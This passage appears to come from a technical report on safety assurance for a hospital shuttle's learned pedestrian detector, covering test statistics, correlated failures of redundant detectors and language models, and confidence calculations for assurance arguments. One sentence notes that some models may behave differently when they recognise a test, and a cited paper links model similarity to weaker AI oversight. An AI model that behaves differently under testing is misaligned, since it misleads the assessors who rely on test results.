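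### Testing whether patterns improve decisions

Researchers could test whether patterns help reviewers make better decisions by giving reviewers safety cases with known flaws, such as test data from the wrong season. Some reviewers would receive the case in a standard pattern, others the same evidence in ordinary prose, and others the prose with a checklist of common flaws. Each would decide whether to approve the system. The researchers would also need to include sound cases, because otherwise a method that made reviewers reject everything would appear successful.

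A convincing experiment would be fairly large. Suppose reviewers reject 50% of flawed cases written in prose and 70% of those written using a pattern. If each reviewer judges one flawed case, the experiment needs about 90 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Researchers could run the same experiment with and without a language model's list of defeaters, and measure whether reviewers who receive the list stop looking for other flaws.

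## Whether test and operating data meet the assumptions of the statistics

A sound argument for the shuttle's detector still needs a number from testing. The hospital claims that the detector misses fewer than one encounter in a thousand, and the failure-free test rule gives 95% confidence in that claim after 2,995 encounters without a miss. The rule depends on five assumptions, each of which is harder to defend for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

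| Assumption | How it can fail for the detector | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tests follow the operational profile | The team films where and when filming is easy | Too optimistic if hard situations are under-represented, too cautious if they are over-represented |
| One outcome does not affect another | Low sun blinds the camera for a whole afternoon | Usually too optimistic, because a clean run counts for too much |
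| Somebody judges each outcome correctly | Nobody notices that the detector missed a person | Too optimistic for unnoticed misses, too cautious for false ones |
| The system stays the same | The supplier retrains the network, or the lens gets scratched | Either way |
| The environment stays the same | Pedestrians learn that the shuttle stops, and step out closer to it | Either way, though here too optimistic |

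The last two assumptions concern changes to the system or its setting, and an assessor can at least ask whether the new version or setting is no worse than the old one. The first three can fail even without such changes.

### How closely the tests match real use

Engineers can compare the mix of situations in a set of tests with the mix in service. A common measure is the total variation distance,

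D = ½ Σ |π(k) − θ(k)|,

where π(k) is the share of tests in category k and θ(k) is that category's share in service. Identical mixes have a distance of 0, and mixes with nothing in common have a distance of 1. If the detector's miss rate within each category stays the same, its overall miss rate can differ between the two mixes by at most D times the gap between its worst and best categories.

Even a distance of 0.01 can make a claim false. In the earlier example, the hospital's claim became false when one encounter in a hundred shifted from people walking in daylight to wheelchair users at dusk, of whom the detector misses 5%.

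The shares in service are also uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculate a range of distances. The assessor guesses each category's share, y(k), and decides how many observations the guess is worth, n₀. After n real encounters, of which c(k) fall in category k, the estimated share is

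[n₀y(k) + c(k)] / (n₀ + n).

An assessor who can't defend a single value of n₀ calculates the distance for a low value and a high one.

Suppose hospital staff guess that wheelchair users at dusk make up 5% of encounters, but a video of 600 encounters shows only three, or 0.5%. If the guess is given the same weight as 20 observed encounters, the estimated share is about 0.6%. If it is given the weight of 200, the share is about 1.6%. The detector's overall miss rate is then about 0.0007 or 0.0012. The claim is true at the lower rate but false at the higher one, so the team needs more video.

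This range covers uncertainty about the guess but not sampling error. Three encounters in 600 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share between about 0.1% and 1.5%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,600 synthetic driving scenarios in 32 categories, with extra weight on difficult conditions. They report a distance between 0.001 and 0.005, but this is little evidence of how well the method works on real data. The scenarios are about 0.11 from the assumed mix in service, based on the frequencies and weights they give. The published distance also shrinks almost in proportion to n₀, as it would if the 1,600 test scenarios had also been used as the record of real operation. The researchers warn that test scenarios and operating data often come from the same source in practice, which can hide a bias that both share.

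### When failures come in clusters

The test rule treats 3,000 encounters as 3,000 separate chances to fail. On a campus, many of them may involve the same nurse crossing at the same time every morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent such dependence with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n tests without a failure is

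(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent and this becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.5, failures come in runs that average two. A detector that misses one person in a thousand would then have a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests instead of 5%, and the hospital would need about 6,000 tests to bring that back to 5%. If λ is 0.9, the runs average ten and the hospital would need about 30,000 tests.

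λ is usually unknown. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states only a probability φ that failures cluster, and the calculation assumes the worst case for how they cluster. In that case λ is 1, so every test has the same outcome as the first, and thousands of failure-free tests provide no more evidence than one.

The table applies Salako and Zhao's method, with a 1% doubt about clustering and no misses, to the assessor from the earlier example, who is 80% confident that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000.

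| Encounters without a miss | Confidence in one miss per 1,000, assuming independence | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,731 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| 22,000 | Almost 100% | 89.9% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 35.0% |

At first, the doubt adds only a little to the testing needed. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 2,060 encounters instead of 1,731. But a detector that misses one person in 10,000 should miss about two in 22,000 encounters, and has only an 11% chance of missing none. So 22,000 encounters without a recorded miss begin to suggest that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be easy, a procedure that never generates the inputs that cause failures, and a judge who doesn't notice failures.

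In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes the test results are independent can be 99% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of just 0.35% to failures clustering, that bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times higher.

The independence assumption is reasonable for a system that rarely has to act, such as a reactor's protection system, if the software and its surroundings return to the same state between demands. Doubt about independence also matters less if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system would pass any number of tests. This cannot help the learned detector, but it can help the shuttle's emergency-brake program. If an assessor is 90% confident that the program is perfect and has a 1% doubt about clustering, a growing failure-free record raises confidence in any small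 failure bound towards about 98.9% and never lowers it.

A few isolated failures can also help in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that every test has the same outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successful tests required. This works only if the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets its developers' target exceeds the doubt about clustering. Otherwise, isolated failures reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it.

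### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting the detector's misses requires knowing when a pedestrian was there. People who review the shuttle's video may overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector, and each miss they overlook is counted as a success.

If reviewers notice only 80% of misses, 2,995 encounters with no recorded miss support a claim of at most one miss in 800 encounters. The hospital would need about 3,740 such encounters to support a claim of at most one in 1,000. It could estimate the share of misses that reviewers notice by mixing known misses into the clips they review, but only if these resemble the misses it doesn't know about. If reviewers never notice people in dark clothing beside a hedge, having them watch more clips won't reveal those misses. Reviewers' mistakes can also make the detector look worse than it is, for example if one labels a statue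 as a person.

If an intervention such as emergency braking stops the shuttle and nobody is hurt, the video doesn't show whether the shuttle would otherwise have hit someone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how engineers can use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Waymo has done this for its cars, including simulating how other road users might have reacted. The result depends on the simulation model, and a wrong model can make a necessary stop look like a false alarm.

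### A log that leaves out the type of failure

Even a log that records every failure can lack important information. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, with probability P, or miss a danger, with probability Q. The assessor wants to show that P + Q is small enough.

If the log distinguishes k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed dangers in n decisions, the probability of that record is

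P^k₁ Q^k₂ (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂).

If it gives only the total number of failures, k, the probability is

(P + Q)^k (1 − P − Q)^(n − k).

The two expressions are the same when there are no failures, but the missing detail can make a very large difference after one failure.

In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target of at most 1.09 failures per 10 billion decisions, and assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. After about 900 billion decisions without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the total failure rate is below about 1.098 per 10 billion. In the worst case, the odds are 19 to 1 that the monitor just meets the target rather than having a rate just above this bound.

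Then the monitor fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the good monitor is almost as likely to have produced it as the bad one, so the odds hardly change. After about 9 billion more successful decisions, the assessor is 95% confident again.

Now suppose the log shows a false alarm. The assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's failures are nearly all missed dangers, with false alarms at the minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵, while a bad monitor's failures are nearly all false alarms. In that case, the bad monitor is about 110,000 times more likely than the good one to raise a false alarm, and confidence falls to about 0.02%. Restoring it takes about 14 trillion more successful decisions, roughly 1,500 times as many as with the less detailed log. If the minimum rate were a thousand times higher, restoring confidence would still take nearly 6 trillion.

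An assessor with the less detailed log isn't necessarily being careful by treating every failure as a missed danger, the more harmful type. A failure lowers confidence most when it is of a type that a good monitor might almost never make. If the assessor knows that all such monitors miss some dangers, but can't rule out a monitor that never raises a false alarm, a false alarm lowers confidence more than a missed danger does.

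Salako and Muhammad's cautious alternative is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence. However, if the assessor can set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type, one failure reduces the lowest confidence to zero, and no later record can raise it.

The hospital's problem is easier because its claim covers only missed pedestrians. Under the ordinary test rule, it can safely count every unexplained failure as a miss. It should still record the type of each failure, since false alarms can injure passengers too.

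### What simulated miles can add

Simulation is most useful for situations that rarely occur on the road. The shuttle meets a wheelchair user at dusk about once every three days, so collecting 10,000 such encounters would take more than 90 years. If engineers simulate 10,000 and the detector misses 500, they can multiply this 5% miss rate by the 0.5% share of real encounters that involve wheelchair users at dusk, and conclude that these encounters add 0.00025 to the overall miss rate. Importance sampling extends this idea by simulating difficult situations more often than they really occur, then weighting each result by how common the situation is in service.

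More simulated runs reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot correct a difference between the simulator and the campus. If the system misses real wheelchair users at dusk twice as often as simulated ones, another million simulated runs will not reveal it. The hospital could stage 100 real encounters on a closed road. At the simulator's miss rate of 5%, the team would expect five misses, so it might treat ten or more as a warning. But if the true miss rate were 10%, the warning would appear only about 55% of the time.

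An assessor could treat the simulator as an earlier setting and state how confident they are that the system performs no worse on the campus. As with winter and summer driving, more simulated successes would then raise confidence only up to a limit. Some general-purpose models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would further weaken the comparison.

Salako and Muhammad say that methods that speed up testing by concentrating on rare events typically need detailed data, complete priors or validated simulation models. They also cite Zhao and others, who argue that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and for judging how much risk remains and how faithful the simulator is.

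### Which doubts the statistics can handle

Statisticians can reply that an assessor who doubts an assumption should include the doubt in the calculation and see how much more evidence it requires. Salako and Zhao follow the statistician David Draper's approach of replacing a doubtful model with a broader one that contains it as a special case. For the hospital, a 1% doubt about independence adds about 330 encounters, or less than six days of service. If the same doubt had made the target unreachable, the hospital would have known to look for better evidence before it started testing.

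Salako and Muhammad extend this to a model that includes both failure types and dependence between successive decisions. Unless the assessor is certain that decisions are independent, a long enough clean record lowers worst-case confidence in this model too.

The broader models also make assumptions. In Klotz's model, each outcome depends directly only on the previous one, and the strength of that dependence never changes. The model would therefore poorly describe a detector that works well all summer and fails repeatedly every winter. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* makes the more general point that a result is conservative only for a particular model, set of observations, prior belief and claim.

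These methods still leave several problems open:

- Salako and Muhammad do not model wrong labels, uncertain failure counts or near misses.
- They restrict their results to periods without a significant change in the software or its environment. Methods for no-worse-than claims can compare two periods, but gradual change within a period is harder to handle.
- They do not convert a failure rate per decision into a rate of harm per hour or mile.
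- Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that scenarios are independent of each other, and leave correlated scenarios and shared data sources for future work.

None of these methods deals with unrepresentative tests, clustered failures and wrong labels all at once. The hospital should probably improve its labels first, because every other calculation starts from the number of misses people noticed.

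## Whether separate learned components fail independently

The hospital could add a second pedestrian detector from another supplier and have the shuttle brake if either detector reports a person. If each detector misses one encounter in ten thousand, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss once in a hundred million encounters, but this is valid only if the detectors' misses are independent. Testing the pair to support that figure would take about 300 million encounters without a joint miss, or nearly 14,000 years at 60 encounters a day.

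The multiplication is valid only if the detectors fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Software engineers hoped for the same independence in the late 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without communicating, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

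Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams do not guarantee separate failures. They imagine a large population of versions that different teams might write. Let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on input x, which later writers call the difficulty of x. If two teams work without contact, both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in real use, this gives

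P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the answer if the components fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the same 1% of inputs make each channel fail a tenth of the time, and neither channel fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on one input in a thousand, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times more often. If the first channel has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second channel's chance of failing is one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

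The shuttle's detector has the same problem. In the earlier example, its miss rate ranges from 0.02% for people walking in daylight to 5% for wheelchair users at dusk. If a second detector has the same rates, and the two fail independently within each group, both will miss the same person in about 13 encounters per million. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives 0.4 per million instead. Wheelchair users at dusk make up 0.5% of encounters but account for 97% of the joint misses. The true figure would probably be higher than 13, because some wheelchair users at dusk are harder to see than others.

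Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. In one of their examples, an average version fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and the designers want the vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee's model requires 17. If more than half of the population fails on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty and chose these examples by judgement.

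### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the best-known measurements in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

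Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates.

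About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two angles that show three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten to remove problems found in an earlier experiment.

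Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this experimentally. Their critics' study had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A later NASA experiment used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and its results were also inconsistent with independence.

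The same reply shows that voting reduced failures about 17-fold. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 0.004%. Multiplying the individual rates, which assumes independent failures, would have predicted about 0.0001%, a reduction of more than 600-fold.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written in three languages by AI coding agents, using agents and models from several companies. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when the expected number was 115 if they failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference.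 Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Image models

These experiments tested ordinary programs, some of them written by an AI system. Trained image classifiers show similar dependence, and most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

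If two models are each 75% accurate and are either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, they must both be wrong on 17.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 6%. When one is wrong, the other is wrong 70% of the time.

Using a different network design seems to make failures only a little more independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that networks from different design families made errors on largely the same images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that classifiers retrained with different sets of labels or different underlying networks still gave similar answers, which differed from people's.

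Changing the training method or the data reduces shared errors more than changing the architecture does. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 models and found that errors overlapped less as the models' training diverged. A new random starting point had the smallest effect, followed by different training settings, a different architecture and a different training objective, and a different dataset had the largest. A hospital that wants a second detector that makes different errors should therefore ask how the supplier trained it and on which images, as well as which kind of network it uses.

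Models that combine images and text show the same pattern. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them on questions about pictures. The correlation between their results was 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they succeed and fail together. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

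### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and pairs of accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

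*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. One possible reason is that better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in conventional programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

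In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies were correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a model with openly published weights.

When failures are rare, multiplying their probabilities can greatly underestimate how often they occur together, even if the correlation between them is small. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one encounter in 1,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about one encounter in 14,000, which is 71 times the rate under independence. At 0.42, both would miss about one in 2,400. These correlations come from language models with far higher error rates, so they illustrate the effect but cannot predict how two pedestrian detectors would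 behave.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Mistakes in an answer key can also make every model appear to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about its own estimation questions. In that study, 30 estimates from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

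### How diversity can help

Dependence reduces the benefit of a second component but does not necessarily remove it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined two models that had been trained very differently. Their individual accuracies were 76.5% and 75.5%, and their combined accuracy was 83.4%.

The benefit of using separate components depends on how the system combines them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote cannot use one correct model among many wrong ones. A shuttle that brakes when either of its detectors reports a person needs only one of them to detect the person, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one.

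Adding voters also stops helping at some point. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for a simple model in which all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated. If each is right 90% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, the majority's error rate stays above about 3.5% however many voters there are.

Different sensors offer a better reason to expect different failures. If two channels come from different processes, each has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

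P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both components. Suppose a camera fails only in low sun and a laser only in fog. If low sun and fog never occur together, the covariance is negative and the two sensors never fail together, which is better than independence. But if both sensors have difficulty detecting a person half-hidden behind a hedge, the covariance may be positive. The physics of the sensors gives a reason to hope the covariance is low, but its value has to be measured. Bloomfield and Rushby list diversity as one way to reduce the trust placed in a guard's perception.

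An average improvement is also a poor guide to any particular system. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest each failed on about 416 inputs per million, so hardly any group was close to the average. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made but not mistakes that members shared, so an assessor would need to know whether the programs in a particular system shared mistakes.

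### What an assessor may claim

An assessor who knows nothing about joint failures can still conclude that two detectors fail together no more often than the better one fails. For the detectors at the start of this section, that means at most one encounter in ten thousand, rather than the one in a hundred million obtained by assuming independence. This limit does not apply to the argument for a possibly perfect guard, because that argument does not multiply two failure rates.

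To claim more, the assessor can treat the pair as one system and apply the failure-free test rule to it. The table shows the strongest claims for two detectors that each miss at most one encounter in a thousand. The claims in the last three rows have 95% confidence and require both detectors to process the same representative encounters.

| Evidence about joint misses | Both detectors miss at most |
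|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| None in 22,000 encounters (one year) | 1 in 7,300 |
| None in 300,000 encounters | 1 in 100,000 |
| None in 3 million encounters | 1 in a million |

Multiplication would have produced the figure in the last row immediately, without any of those 3 million encounters.

Splitting the calculation does not reduce the amount of data needed. The joint miss rate equals the first detector's miss rate times the share of its misses that the second detector also makes. In a year, the first detector should miss about 22 people. If the second finds all 22, the hospital can be 95% confident that the second detector misses no more than about 13% of the people the first one misses. Multiplying 13% by the first detector's miss rate of one in a thousand gives nearly the same result as the second row of the table.

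The hospital could collect difficult cases faster. If 3,000 representative recordings of wheelchair users at dusk contained no joint miss, that group would add at most about 5 joint misses per million encounters. The other 99.5% of encounters would still need their own evidence, including situations nobody has yet recognised as difficult.

How the hospital collects its recordings matters even more here than for a single detector. If the shuttle saves video only when one of the detectors reports a person, the log can never contain a joint miss, and the pair will appear never to miss anyone. Staff should review video chosen at random, or use a third source such as a fixed camera at the crossing. They should store both detectors' outputs for every encounter, with the lighting, the weather and the kind of pedestrian, so that an assessor can see which situations are hard for both. If the hospital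 adds a third detector, it should count how often all three miss the same person, since Chen shows that this cannot be determined from pairwise figures.

The suppliers should also disclose any training images, labels or pre-trained weights that their detectors share. The hospital could use any overlap to decide where to look first for joint misses, but a lack of overlap would not prove that the detectors fail independently.

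## Whether confidence in a whole argument can be calculated

An assurance case for the shuttle may contain dozens of claims, each uncertain to some degree, but the hospital's director has to make one decision about whether to start the service. The director would like to know how probable it is that the top claim is true. That probability would also help the engineers compare two versions of the argument and decide when they have done enough work.

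Both words and numbers can mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also recall that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on calculated risk estimates although engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather.

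Suppose the shuttle's top claim needs ten lower claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assessor knows nothing about how the doubts are related, the worst case is that no two claims are false together. The ten doubts of 5% add to 50%, so the assessor can guarantee only 50% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. If all ten doubts have a single cause, confidence stays at 95%.

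The calculated confidence also depends on how finely a team divides its argument. One team might make a single claim about the brakes and hold it with 95% confidence. Another might split it into five claims and hold each with 95% confidence, which gives 77% overall if the doubts are independent. The second team would get the lower figure even if it had examined the brakes more carefully.

### One small argument, three methods

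The claim that the shuttle stops for any pedestrian in its path at 10 metres or more is true only if the claims about the detector and the brakes are both true. The assessor is 85% confident in the claim about the detector and 95% confident in the one about the brakes.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect claims to whatever affects them, with a table of probabilities for each. Suppose the detector and brake claims both depend on whether the site survey described the campus correctly, and the assessor is 90% confident that it did. If the survey is right, the assessor is 90% confident in the detector and 98% in the brakes. If it is wrong, these figures fall to 40% and 68%. The probability that both claims are true is then

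0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.82,

compared with 0.81 if the claims were independent. The assessor can also use the network in reverse. If a trial proves the brake claim false, confidence in the survey falls from 90% to 36%, and confidence in the detector falls from 85% to 58%. The disadvantage is the number of probabilities required. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can need a table of 1,024, and few assessors could defend them all.

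With Dempster–Shafer belief functions, the assessor can leave some weight uncommitted where evidence is missing. For the detector, the assessor might put 0.8 on "true", 0.1 on "false" and leave 0.1 uncommitted. For the brakes, the weights might be 0.9, 0 and 0.1. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the weight on both claims being true is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The weight against the top claim is 0.1, and the remaining 0.18 is uncommitted. The assessor can therefore report confidence in the top claim as a range from 72% to 90%.

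In subjective logic, these three weights are called belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It also uses a base rate, the probability the assessor would give a claim without any evidence, which is often one half. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives an expected probability of 85% for the detector and 95% for the brakes, as before. The standard rule for combining two independent claims gives a belief of 0.78, a disbelief of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.12. The base rate for the pair is one quarter, so the expected probability is again 81%.

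The three methods give similar answers here because they start from similar judgements. The last two also show how much of the answer reflects missing evidence, which a figure of 81% alone would not show.

### Two methods from 2026

Even perfect evidence leaves some doubt if the steps of the argument are uncertain. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use subjective logic to give each link in an argument an "opinion", with values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their example, a true premise supports its conclusion with belief 0.95 and uncertainty 0.05, while a false premise makes the conclusion false. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is 0.86. With more realistic, mixed evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

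The choice of rule for combining claims can matter more than the evidence. In the same example, two claims support the conclusion that the team has dealt with a hazard, but one of them has no evidence. Herd and colleagues treat the two as independent sources of support, so the missing evidence does not lower the pair's belief, which is 0.95 when the other claim's evidence is perfect. If they had treated both claims as necessary, it would have been about 0.32. They also acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset, and that larger arguments require assessors to supply many more opinions.

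Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update confidence while a learned component is running. They tested the method in a simulator on a detector of traffic cones. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, they calculate

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2),

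which gives a belief of 0.956. They then add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset.

While the system runs, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations raise belief gradually, but a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. For example, two violations in ten frames give that window a disbelief of one sixth. If the penalty moves the same fraction of the original belief to disbelief, belief falls from 0.96 to about 0.80, whereas adding the new counts would barely change it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a prompt response more important than an exact Bayesian update.

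This is a reasonable way to design an alarm, but the result is not a probability that the claim is true. Neither is the starting value of 0.956, which is essentially the share of cones that the detector found. If the tests are representative, an assessor should be almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones but less than 99%. The monitor also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone, and nobody has that information about pedestrians on a campus.

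### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

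One counterexample concerned an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for hazard 20 with evidence that mostly counted against the claim. They then merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single hazard, without changing the system or the remaining evidence.

| Version of the argument | Support for the top claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.80 | 0.10 |
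| Evidence mostly against the claim about hazard 20 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| The same, with hazards 1 to 19 counted as one | 0.08 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the argument still counts as acceptable because the good evidence about other hazards hides the bad evidence about hazard 20. In the third row, counting the hazards differently makes the argument unacceptable.

In another counterexample, a Bayesian network gave 89% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 85% confident that the hazard analysis was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that confidence to 0.1%, the network still gave 86% confidence in safety. A third method's rating depended on whether there was information about the competence of the people who wrote and checked a hazard log. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the highest rating because there was plenty of information about them.

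A method that fails on extreme cases could still help assessors most of the time, and these results do not show that probability theory is wrong. But the method's supporters would have to show by experiment that it helps, and Graydon and Holloway found little such evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged argument steps on a five-point scale. Their judgements typically differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the kind of step. However, the experimenters had used the same students' judgements to set up the method.

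Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for future methods. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results, and systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

### Soundness first, probability second

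Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should judge whether an argument is sound without using probability. In Assurance 2.0, a team first checks that each step follows and that the evidence is strong enough, then looks for defeaters. Only an argument that passes both stages gets a numerical confidence. The bad evidence about hazard 20 would therefore stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average.

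They have also changed their calculations. They used to multiply the confidence in each claim, or add up the doubts, as in the example with ten claims. They no longer recommend this for general use because the result keeps falling towards the top of the argument and takes little account of how the claims support each other. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of support:

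- If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automatic code inspection, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, so confidence is 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence that the two are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is about 90%.
- If the claims cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in them, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.
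- If every step in a sequence has to work, the older calculations can still be appropriate.

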